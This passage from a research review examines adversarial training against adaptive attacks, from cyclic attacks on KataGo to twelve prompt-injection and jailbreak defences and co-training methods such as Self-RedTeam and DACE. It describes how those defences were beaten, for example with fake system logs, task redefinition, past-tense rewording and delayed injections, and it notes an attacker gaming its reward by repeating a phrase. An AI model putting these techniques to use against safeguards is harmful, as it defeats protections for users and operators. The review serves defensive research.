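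The researchers trained the ninth attacker only to test the final defender. It won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when the defender used 65,536. During training, the attacker had never faced a defender using more than 512 visits, so its strategy also worked against much more search than it had trained against.

The attacker that won 81% of games against the final defender had not taken part in the nine rounds. That was at 512 visits; at 4,096 it won only 4%. A second separate attacker won 91% and 5% at the same settings. The ninth attacker's results show that the final defender was not safe at high search, but the researchers might have concluded that it was fairly safe if they had used only these two attackers.

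Low win rates are also hard to interpret because attackers can improve suddenly during training. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip), then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the attacker stuck at 4% would eventually have made a similar jump.

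### Changing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group will survive, which fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision-transformer Go program from scratch through self-play, and they estimate that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

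This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. The program even misjudged a cyclic position on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are much shorter. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a far deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that makes the same misjudgement is unlikely to exploit it.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done better, though on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained the network on human games, then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained a cyclic pattern. The attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time.

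Both networks learned from the same human games, so the difference probably comes from the architecture. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so its resistance to new attacks remains untested. KataGo trained with hand-made positions also did well against the original attacker until researchers fine-tuned that attacker. Tseng and colleagues' results are also limited because they did not attack the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024.

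### Why the defences missed new attacks

The attackers used in training did not find the new attacks, but a later run with the same algorithm and the same type of small network did. So neither the attacker's permitted moves nor its architecture had prevented the earlier attackers from finding them.

Nearly all the attacks were also cyclic. The attackers from the nine rounds varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues judge that these differences hardly matter to a human, who can defend against all the cyclic attacks in much the same way. An amateur who understood the first attack would probably have resisted the rest. The programs trained on many games that the ring decided, yet they did not learn a rule that covered every version.

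Poor generalisation therefore explains much of the failure, and a lack of variety in the training attacks explains the rest. Each attacker tended to repeat one style, and some consecutive attackers had similar styles, so nine rounds gave the defender fewer than nine clearly different versions to learn from. Tseng and colleagues name both problems, which are connected because a defender that generalised better would need fewer examples.

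The defenders generalised to some extent. Over the first four rounds, they became steadily better at resisting the fine-tuned cyclic attacker from the hand-made-position experiments, although none had trained against it. That attacker won only 5% of games against the final defender. The ninth attacker also generalised, winning 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never faced. Defending against one cyclic attack can help against another, but how much is hard to predict.

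### How the starting point changes the attack

Tseng and colleagues started training the gift attacker from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) of the original cyclic attacker, taken before that attacker had learned the cyclic strategy. They chose this checkpoint to encourage exploration. The attackers that started from later checkpoints all learned cyclic attacks.

The table compares the attackers by starting point. The training column includes only the GPU-days added after that point, and the win rates are against the program each attacker trained to beat.

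| Program under attack | Attacker's starting point | Attack found | Added training (GPU-days) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | Cyclic | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | Gift | about 1,700 | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | Cyclic | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
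| After nine rounds | Eighth attacker | Cyclic | 1,005 | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Early checkpoint | Cyclic | about 1,240 | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Original cyclic attacker | Cyclic | 211 | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | Cyclic | 409 | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Starting from the early checkpoint made the gift attack possible but did not guarantee it. Another attacker with the same starting point, trained against the final defender of the nine rounds, found a cyclic attack instead. Both attackers from the early checkpoint did poorly at high search, but a later start did not ensure a stronger attack. The attacker in the sixth row started late and won only 5% of games at 4,096 visits. The runs also differed in their opponents and training schedules, so comparing them does not isolate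 the effect of the starting point.

Another run started an attacker from KataGo's own 2022 network. After 50 million training steps, the attacker's win rate against that network had not improved, whereas other attackers had made clear progress by then. A strong Go player was apparently a worse starting point than a weak one, although this run might have improved with more training.

The gift attack exposed a weakness that was probably older than the defence, since Wu found that earlier KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attack. Yet the gift attacker won no games against KataGo's 2022 network or the vision transformer, even when those programs used only four visits. An attacker can be so specialised in beating one program that its failure against another is little evidence that the other program lacks the same weakness.

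### What the defences achieved

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders to stop known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The difference was greatest in the fourth round, when the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the attacker 1,195, although the researchers later thought they could have skipped about 420 of the attacker's GPU-days.

This is consistent with Tseng and colleagues' finding that attackers often needed only a small fraction of the defended program's computing power, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's ordinary training and the training of the attackers it practised against. They put the ninth attacker's computing power at 26% of the final defender's, for example. An attack can therefore take much less computing power than building a superhuman Go program but much more than fixing one weakness in it.

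The compute needed to find attacks also limited the defence, since each round needed a new attacker. After the fifth round, the researchers no longer expected to have enough compute to train attackers that could beat the defender at high search, and they gave most of the remaining attackers a fixed amount of training. Some of those attackers were weak, so the next defender may have learned little from them.

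Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks, including latent adversarial training, which attacks a network's internal activations. They also suggest training against a population of opponents. However, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, outside Go, a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every agent trained with two such methods.

The defences did make some attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research, notes that attackers needed more training against the defended programs than against the original KataGo. But the defences helped mainly when the defender used more search. At 256 visits, one new attacker was winning more than 60% of games against the final defender after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At higher search, the same attacker made almost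 no progress.

Once an attack has been found, other people may be able to use it with little effort. The expert Go player on Tseng and colleagues' team studied the new attackers' games and tried to copy their attacks without computer assistance. Using the large-ring attack, he beat KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The earlier fine-tuned cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. The large-ring attack took hundreds of GPU-days to find, but that would not protect KataGo from someone who had seen the games.

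Go should be a favourable setting for defence, because the programs are far stronger than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Defences that fail in Go may therefore also fail in less controlled settings. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these win rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed against other kinds of AI.

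## Language-model defences tested on attacks outside their training

Like the defended Go programs, language-model defences have done badly against new attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Most of these defences had been trained on fixed or weak attacks, or on no attacks at all. The results are therefore stronger evidence against that kind of training than against co-training, in which the attacker keeps adapting to the defender.

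### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a defensive prompt that its designers optimised against existing attacks. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers retrain the model. Four others are separate filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

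Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training ran 32 sessions for each test case, with five attempts per session. It received the defended system's reply and a score after each attempt, and GRPO then updated its weights. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

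The search attack did not change the attacker's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then wrote eight new candidates at a time, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown which failed attempts were closer to succeeding.

More than 500 people took part in the human competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. The search attack used 80 scenarios from the same benchmark.

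Defences that change the prompt gave little protection. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search also beat three of the four filters at least 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence.

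These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it.

### Three defences that retrain the model

StruQ fine-tunes a model on data containing simulated prompt injections to teach it not to follow instructions in that data. Nasr and colleagues let their reinforcement-learning attacker add text before the data to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attack worked in every case they tested, mostly by imitating instructions from the system's operator.

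The attacker also found a way to get high scores without a meaningful attack. When it could choose the target phrase as well as the surrounding text, it repeated the phrase many times, which scored well because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. Nasr and colleagues recommend looking at how attacks work as well as at their scores.

MetaSecAlign's training was broader. According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), MetaSecAlign's developers trained it to prefer replies that follow the user's instruction over replies that follow an injected one. To improve generalisation, they placed the injections at random positions and used replies that the model had written itself. *Learning to Inject* reports that familiar template attacks succeeded at or near 0% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version.

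Static attacks on MetaSecAlign were reported to succeed 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time. The table compares MetaSecAlign with the model it started from, Llama-3.3 70B, and with two other models. None of them had an additional defence. The static column uses a single fixed template, so MetaSecAlign's rate there differs slightly from 2%.

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
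|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training had some effect. Among scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries was 37 instead of 14, a small obstacle for an automated attacker. The defence may also have failed partly because the setting changed. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on template injections without tool calls, whereas an AgentDojo agent uses tools throughout.

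The search used fake system logs, claims that the user's task was already finished, other languages and various encodings. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. MetaSecAlign had learned to resist particular versions of known strategies, but new versions still worked.

An adaptive test can also be too weak. *PISmith* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign on 13 benchmarks, where three search methods succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning on 100 examples from one of those benchmarks succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and 100% of the time within ten attempts. An evaluator who ran only the search methods would have reported that the defence resisted adaptive attacks fairly well.

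Circuit Breakers is a jailbreak defence that trains the model to redirect internal activations associated with harmful output towards a refusal. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it on 100% of the HarmBench requests. This shows that the defence did not generalise as its designers had hoped, but it is less direct evidence about attacks missing from training, because the method aims to block harmful output whatever prompt produces it.

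### Automated search compared with people

People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios, which covered all the AgentDojo defences and several underlying models. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each.

The comparison favours the people, because many of them attempted each scenario independently while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would improve the search significantly, since its results varied a lot. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

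The gap is therefore mostly between one attacker and a large, varied group, which had a wider reach than any single member. Such a group is still a realistic threat, because a public system faces many people at once and one successful attack may be enough.

The competition's success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants varied greatly in skill and effort, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly, so the average is a poor measure of what a capable attacker can do.

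### DataSentinel's inner attacker

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, trained with a min-max objective, that checks untrusted text before the main model reads it. The detector is itself a language model, and it is told to repeat a random seven-letter key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an injected instruction, the detector will probably follow it and fail to repeat the key, so a missing key indicates an attack. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector to be easier to hijack, which makes this signal stronger.

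During training, the inner attacker tries to solve:

$$\max_{x_c}\Bigl[-\ell\bigl(k,\,g(x_c)\bigr)-\alpha\,\ell\bigl(y_e,\,f(x_c)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_c$ is the text containing the attack, $k$ is the key, $g(x_c)$ is the detector's output, $f(x_c)$ is the main model's output, and $y_e$ is the output the attacker wants from the main model. The loss $\ell$ is small when an output matches its target, so the attacker does well if the detector returns the key and the main model obeys the injection. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two aims. The outer step then trains the detector to return the key on clean text and not return it on these attacks.

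Solving this problem separately for every pair of tasks would have been too slow, so Liu and colleagues gave the attack a fixed form: the clean text, joining text, and then an injected instruction with its data. The search could change only the joining text. It ran for three rounds of ten steps, using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to replace word fragments. All 500 training tasks asked for a short summary. The whole fine-tuning run took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost about $0.90 to rent.

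Liu and colleagues later tested the detector against an attack that could rewrite the entire text and was always designed to make the main model classify the sentiment of a passage. When the user had asked for any of six other tasks, the detector missed at most 6% of attacks, while a version trained without the inner attacker missed between 16% and 43%. The two versions also differed in other training settings, but the result suggests that optimising attacks during training, even with this narrow attacker, gave protection beyond the attacks it produced.

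When the user had also asked for sentiment analysis, the detector missed 87% of the attacks. In that case the attacker can alter the passage so that the model answers the user's own question wrongly, without injecting a new instruction, much as altering a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel it. The training attacks always contained an injected instruction, so the training objective did not cover this kind of attack.

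Nasr and colleagues found another way past the DataSentinel detector. In their test, the user asked for either sentiment analysis or spam detection, and the attacker tried to make the model do the other task. The successful attacks redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. They got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attacker did badly at first, had a few partial successes midway through training and then improved quickly, so a shorter test could have made DataSentinel look secure.

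### Later results against DataSentinel

The method also has a weakness that more training might not fix. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that the key appears in the same prompt as the untrusted text, so an attacker who does not know the key can still write an injection that leads the detector to return it. Their handwritten attack did this without optimisation or access to the model's weights. The detector caught fewer than 13% of attacks for six of the seven injected tasks, including one for which it caught between 1% and 2%. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which was the only kind of task in its training.

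Liu and colleagues had tested DataSentinel on two handwritten attacks similar in aim to the one Choudhary and colleagues later used, and it caught both. The later attack, which worked, used different wording and replaced the whole text instead of adding to it. A developer can therefore test the right kind of attack and still miss a version that works. Choudhary and colleagues argue that adversarial training cannot cover every such version, and that DataSentinel makes the problem worse because it depends on a detector that follows injected instructions.

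They also report that fine-tuning made the detector worse against their attack. The original model missed at most 11.7% of the attacks, while the fine-tuned detector missed 46.5% to 98.7%. But the original model also flagged at least 79% of clean texts as attacks, so its low miss rate does not show it was a useful detector.

Other papers also report failures outside the training conditions. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which introduces a competing detector, reports that DataSentinel made no errors on familiar attacks. On a harder set, DataSentinel missed 55% of attacks and flagged 40% of clean texts. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a short ending that gets injections past the detector when it is optimised with full access to the detector's weights.

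In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), DataSentinel detected 38.3% of the tested attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Its designers had not trained it to detect such attempts, although it had caught every example of one optimised attack with the same goal in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Earlier warnings and what happened next

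Several findings from 2024 had already shown that a defence could do well against one kind of attack and badly against another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released R2D2, a model trained against GCG attacks, together with the HarmBench benchmark. The training kept optimising the attacks against the current model instead of relying on a fixed list. R2D2 resisted GCG much better than it resisted attacks in which another language model rewrote the harmful request.

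GCG is slow, and researchers have since developed faster methods that perturb the embeddings of a prompt's words instead of changing the words themselves. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. One attack tries many random variations of a prompt. Another uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write a prompt that fits the beginning of a harmful reply. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each attack succeeded on, and the last column includes two further attacks.

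| Training | GCG | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Perturbed embeddings and GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion-written prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

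R2D2's weakness has reappeared in newer defences. Training on perturbed embeddings stopped the random variations but not the diffusion-written prompts, while training only on diffusion-written prompts did roughly the reverse. Combining the two gave much better protection, but for 36 requests at least one attack still worked. The combined defence had also trained on the same type of prompt that appeared in the test, so the improvement does not show that it would resist a new type. The combined training also made the model less helpful. On a test for excessive refusal, the model complied with 66% of requests before training and 46% afterwards.

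Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2024 that some models would answer a harmful request if it was reworded as a question about the past. They corrected this in one model by adding past-tense examples to its fine-tuning data. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues still listed past-tense rewording among the simple attacks that work on adversarially trained models. They cited the earlier result and did not repeat the test, so it remains unclear how much the weakness affects newer models.

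Li, Han and colleagues found in 2024 that people could use several messages to get past defences that had resisted automated single-message attacks. Automated attackers can now hold conversations too, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one for exchanges of up to five turns. Attacks spread over several turns are still a problem for defences trained on single turns.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign against prompt injection in 2,002 pairs of episodes. Injections that called for immediate action never succeeded, but those that stayed inactive until the user sent a harmless message later in the conversation succeeded 11.8% of the time. By then, the injected instruction was part of the conversation's history and no longer in the untrusted data, where MetaSecAlign had been trained to ignore instructions. The rate is far below the 96% that the adaptive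 search achieved, but a test with immediate injections alone would have made the defence look perfect.

### How far the results apply to co-training

The search attack usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and it typically beat MetaSecAlign within 37. A capable language model with feedback could beat defences in a modest number of attempts, so the attackers' large computing budgets do not fully explain why so many defences failed. Those budgets may have mattered for the reinforcement-learning attacks.

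None of the twelve defences, including StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers, trained alongside a language model that was learning to attack it. DataSentinel trained against an inner attacker, but that attacker could only replace word fragments in the joining text. The failures of these defences therefore do not show how well a co-trained defender would do. RETA provides some encouraging evidence, since He and colleagues kept average adaptive attack success below 4% on a small set of cases by training on varied, generated attacks.

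R2D2, DataSentinel and the embedding methods are more relevant to co-training, because they updated their attacks as the defender changed. But their inner attackers could make only a narrow range of changes, and the defences still failed against other kinds of attack. A language-model attacker can write much more varied text, but it can also settle on a few strategies, as the earlier experiments on mode collapse showed.

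To test whether co-training avoids these failures, researchers would need to train a new and different attacker against the finished defender. They should also give that attacker a description of the defence. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions. Without a description of MELON, the search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B. With a full description, the search found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

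## Widening what the attacker can find

If a defence fails against unfamiliar attacks, an obvious remedy is to train it against an attacker that finds more of them. Double oracle, a method from game theory, does this systematically by repeatedly adding whichever attack does the most damage to the current defence. Nobody can run the method exactly on a language model, but it shows what an attacker has to find before a developer can trust a low reported loss.

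### Double oracle

In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors that make some routes more costly. Such games have too many options to list. Double oracle starts with a short list for each side and lengthens it only when necessary. Applied to attack and defence, it repeats three steps:

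1. Solve the small game made up of the defenders and attacks listed so far. The solution gives each side a mix (a probability for each of its options) such that neither side could do better by changing only its own mix.
2. For each side, search every option in the full game for the best response to the other side's mix.
3. Add these best responses to the lists and start again. If neither improves on the current result, stop.

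The table shows the procedure run on the earlier example with defenders D1 to D3 and attacks A to C, starting from D1 and A. If two attacks are equally damaging, the attacker picks the one that comes first in the alphabet.

| Round | Defenders listed | Attacks listed | Success rate in the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A | 0.1 | B, which succeeds at 0.9 against D1 |
| 2 | D1 | A, B | 0.9 | D2, which holds B to 0.2 |
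| 3 | D1, D2 | A, B | 0.2 | C, which succeeds at 0.9 against D2 |
| 4 | D1, D2 | A, B, C | 0.9 | D3, which holds C to 0.4 |
| 5 | D1, D2, D3 | A, B, C | 0.4 | nothing |

No mix of D1 and D2 helps in round 4, because attack C succeeds against both at a rate of 0.9. D3 lowers that rate to 0.4, and no other attack does better against D3, so the procedure ends with the best available defence.

If the attacker cannot produce C, its search in round 3 finds no better attack on D2, and the procedure stops. The developer reports a success rate of 0.2, although the true worst case is 0.9. The run's own results would look the same if 0.2 were the true worst case.

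However, the attacker does not need to find every attack. B and C damage D1 equally, and an attacker that picked C in round 1 would have led straight to D3. The procedure would then have stopped at 0.4 without using B.

The stopping rule relies on two bounds. Let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ be the current mixes, and let $v$ be the lowest worst-case success rate that any mix of all the defenders can achieve. Then:

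$$\min_d L(d,\sigma_A)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\max_a L(\sigma_D,a)$$

The left-hand bound holds because the attacker can keep using $\sigma_A$ whatever the defender does, and the right-hand bound holds because the defender can keep using $\sigma_D$. When the two bounds are equal, the procedure has found $v$. But computing the right-hand bound requires the attacker's exact best response. In round 3 the true bounds are 0.2 and 0.9, but an attacker without C computes both as 0.2.

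An approximate best response would be good enough if its error were known. If an attacker always found an attack within 0.05 of the most damaging one, the true worst case could exceed the reported one by at most 0.05. In the example the error is 0.7, and for a trained language model it is unknown.

### Learning the best response

No program can try every possible text, so practical versions of double oracle learn their best responses. Lanctot and colleagues described the general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each side's list now holds policies, such as neural networks that choose moves, and starts with one that acts at random. In each round, the program plays the listed policies against each other to estimate the result of every pairing, then solves the resulting small game for each side's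 mix. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mix, and adds the policy to that side's list.

Training only against the newest opponent is a special case of PSRO called iterated best response. The attackers in the nine rounds of Go retraining learned roughly this way, since each trained against the latest defender. PSRO's mix can also include older opponents, so training rewards a new policy for keeping the skills that beat them.

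*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) points out that PSRO is limited to the policies its best-response step has found so far. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) adds that reinforcement learning does not guarantee a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks. A PSRO run can therefore stop too early for the same reason double oracle stopped at D2.

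According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO still converges to an equilibrium without exact best responses, as long as new policies keep joining both lists. In a finite game, the lists would eventually include every policy. But a message of 100 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has $10^{500}$ possible forms, so this guarantee has little practical use for a language-model developer. An attacker that cannot produce C will also never add it to its list.

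*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the guarantees hold only in two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Language-model attackers often earn extra rewards, for example for the format or variety of their attacks, so their gain is no longer simply the defender's loss.

In robot control, robust adversarial reinforcement learning trained a controller against a single adversary that disturbed it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) extended this to a population of adversaries, which makes it harder for the controller to succeed by adapting to one opponent's habits. But adversaries with the same permitted moves and training method may all miss the same attacks.

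### One model in both roles

Recent methods for language models train an attacker and a defender together without computing PSRO's mixes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles.

The attacker rewrites each request it receives, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender then replies. Both reason before they write, but each sees only the other's final text. A judge model checks whether the request and the reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

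Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender roles reach an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. Their proof assumes that a plain refusal has a reward of zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium cannot be below zero. The attacker is already using the worst prompts for the defender, so no other prompt can lower the reward below that average.

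In this proof, a safe reply is one that the judge scores at zero or above. The researchers acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The proof also assumes an attacker that can choose any prompt. If the attacker can find only some prompts, training can settle at a point where neither side improves, as double oracle did at D2. The argument then covers only the prompts the attacker can find.

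Self-RedTeam still outperformed training on fixed attacks. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, lowered this to 50.5%, and Self-RedTeam lowered it to 37.2%. The defender that saw only fixed attacks had quickly reached almost perfect harmlessness scores in training, but those scores were little evidence of how it handled other attacks.

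The improvement was smaller against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that one language model plans and another carries out. The attack succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% of the time against the trained one.

An attacker that shares weights with the defender may also share its blind spots. KataGo's self-play opponent had the same blind spots as KataGo and did not exploit them. Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker for exposing the defender's failures, which should help, but the attacker may still miss attacks that the shared model does not recognise as attacks.

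### Why reports on diversity disagree

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by sentence embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Tava and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that co-trained attackers became less diverse, but Tava compared each attacker with its own starting point. An attacker can lose diversity during training and still end up more diverse than one trained against a fixed defender, so the findings may be compatible. Tava's experiment partly fits this explanation, since a changing defender delayed the loss of diversity but made little difference by the end.

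Self-RedTeam's attacker also used a clearly wider range of tactics than an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. Adjusted for uneven use, the effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender and 4.6 for Self-RedTeam's, which is still a small part of the list.

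Some disagreement remains. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also report that diversity stayed high throughout self-play, but it did not in Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-training. Differences in the training setup probably matter. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks in their comparison, so training both roles together does not by itself ensure diverse attacks.

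A changing opponent can lead an attacker to learn new strategies. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker to send enemy units against four defenders in a small survival game. When the attacker and defenders trained together, the attacker threatened both sides of the board at once in 94.0% of games, compared with 13.7% for an attacker trained against defenders that acted at random.

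The co-trained games also lasted longer, 83 steps on average compared with 14, which gave the attacker more opportunities to use the tactic. Even adjusted for game length, its use of the tactic was more than four times as high. But every unit was built from a fixed list of traits, such as speed and health, and co-training could not add new ones.

### Rewarding attacks from unused categories

*DACE* (Diversity-Driven Adversarial Co-Evolution; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds on *MAGIC* (2026), a method that trains separate attacker and defender models. DACE adds a store of past successes and a reward for attacks from neglected categories.

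The categories form a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which gives 120 cells. The attacker names its cell whenever it writes an attack. Let $p$ be the share of stored attacks in each cell, and let $H(p)$ be the entropy, which is higher when the attacks are spread more evenly. If adding attack $x$ changes the shares to $p_x$, and adding one from cell $b$ changes them to $p_b$, the diversity reward is:

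$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_x)-H(p)}{\max_b\,[H(p_b)-H(p)]}\right)$$

An attack from one of the least-used cells gets a reward of 1, and an attack from a dominant cell gets 0. The denominator keeps the reward from shrinking as the store grows and each new attack changes the shares less. A failed attack still receives half of its diversity reward, which encourages the attacker to try strategies before they work. DACE also trains the attacker beforehand on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which teach it to state a strategy and then use it.

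The store protects the defender from forgetting old attacks. For each attack, DACE counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ and estimates its chance of working as:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A newly stored attack has one success, so its estimated success rate is two-thirds. Every round multiplies the counts of successes and failures by 0.9, so older results count for less as the defender changes. To choose attacks for retraining, the program draws a random value for each one from the range of success rates that its record supports and takes the highest. It therefore favours attacks that still work but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones. An attack that succeeds once stays in the store after a single failure but is removed if it fails in both of the next two rounds.

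Yu and colleagues compared the attacks from the last 15 training steps, in which DACE's attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55. The entropies were much closer, at 3.457 and 3.382, equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. DACE's attacker therefore visited many more cells but still concentrated on a minority of them. The comparison somewhat favours DACE, because its attacker trained on this grid and named its own cells, whereas the researchers had to classify MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

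The attackers' success rates differed more clearly. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded on 600 harmful requests. The first column of results gives each attacker's average over four models that neither had trained against.

| Attacker | Four unfamiliar models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.46% | 10.50% | 10.33% |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 43.88% | 7.67% | 4.00% |
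| MAGIC, 300 steps | 14.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
| DACE, 150 steps | 63.46% | 15.00% | 4.50% |
| DACE, 300 steps | 67.71% | 16.33% | 5.33% |

MAGIC's attacker grew weaker late in training and ended up worse than the untrained model. A developer who tested MAGIC's defender only against that attacker would have reported an attack success rate of 3.83%, but DACE's attacker succeeded more than four times as often against the same defender.

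DACE's defender has a milder version of the same problem. DACE's own attacker succeeded against it 5.33% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute this low rate to a strong defence, and the attacker's success against other models supports that explanation. But the untrained attacker succeeded against the same defender 10.33% of the time, so DACE's attacker was not close to a best response.

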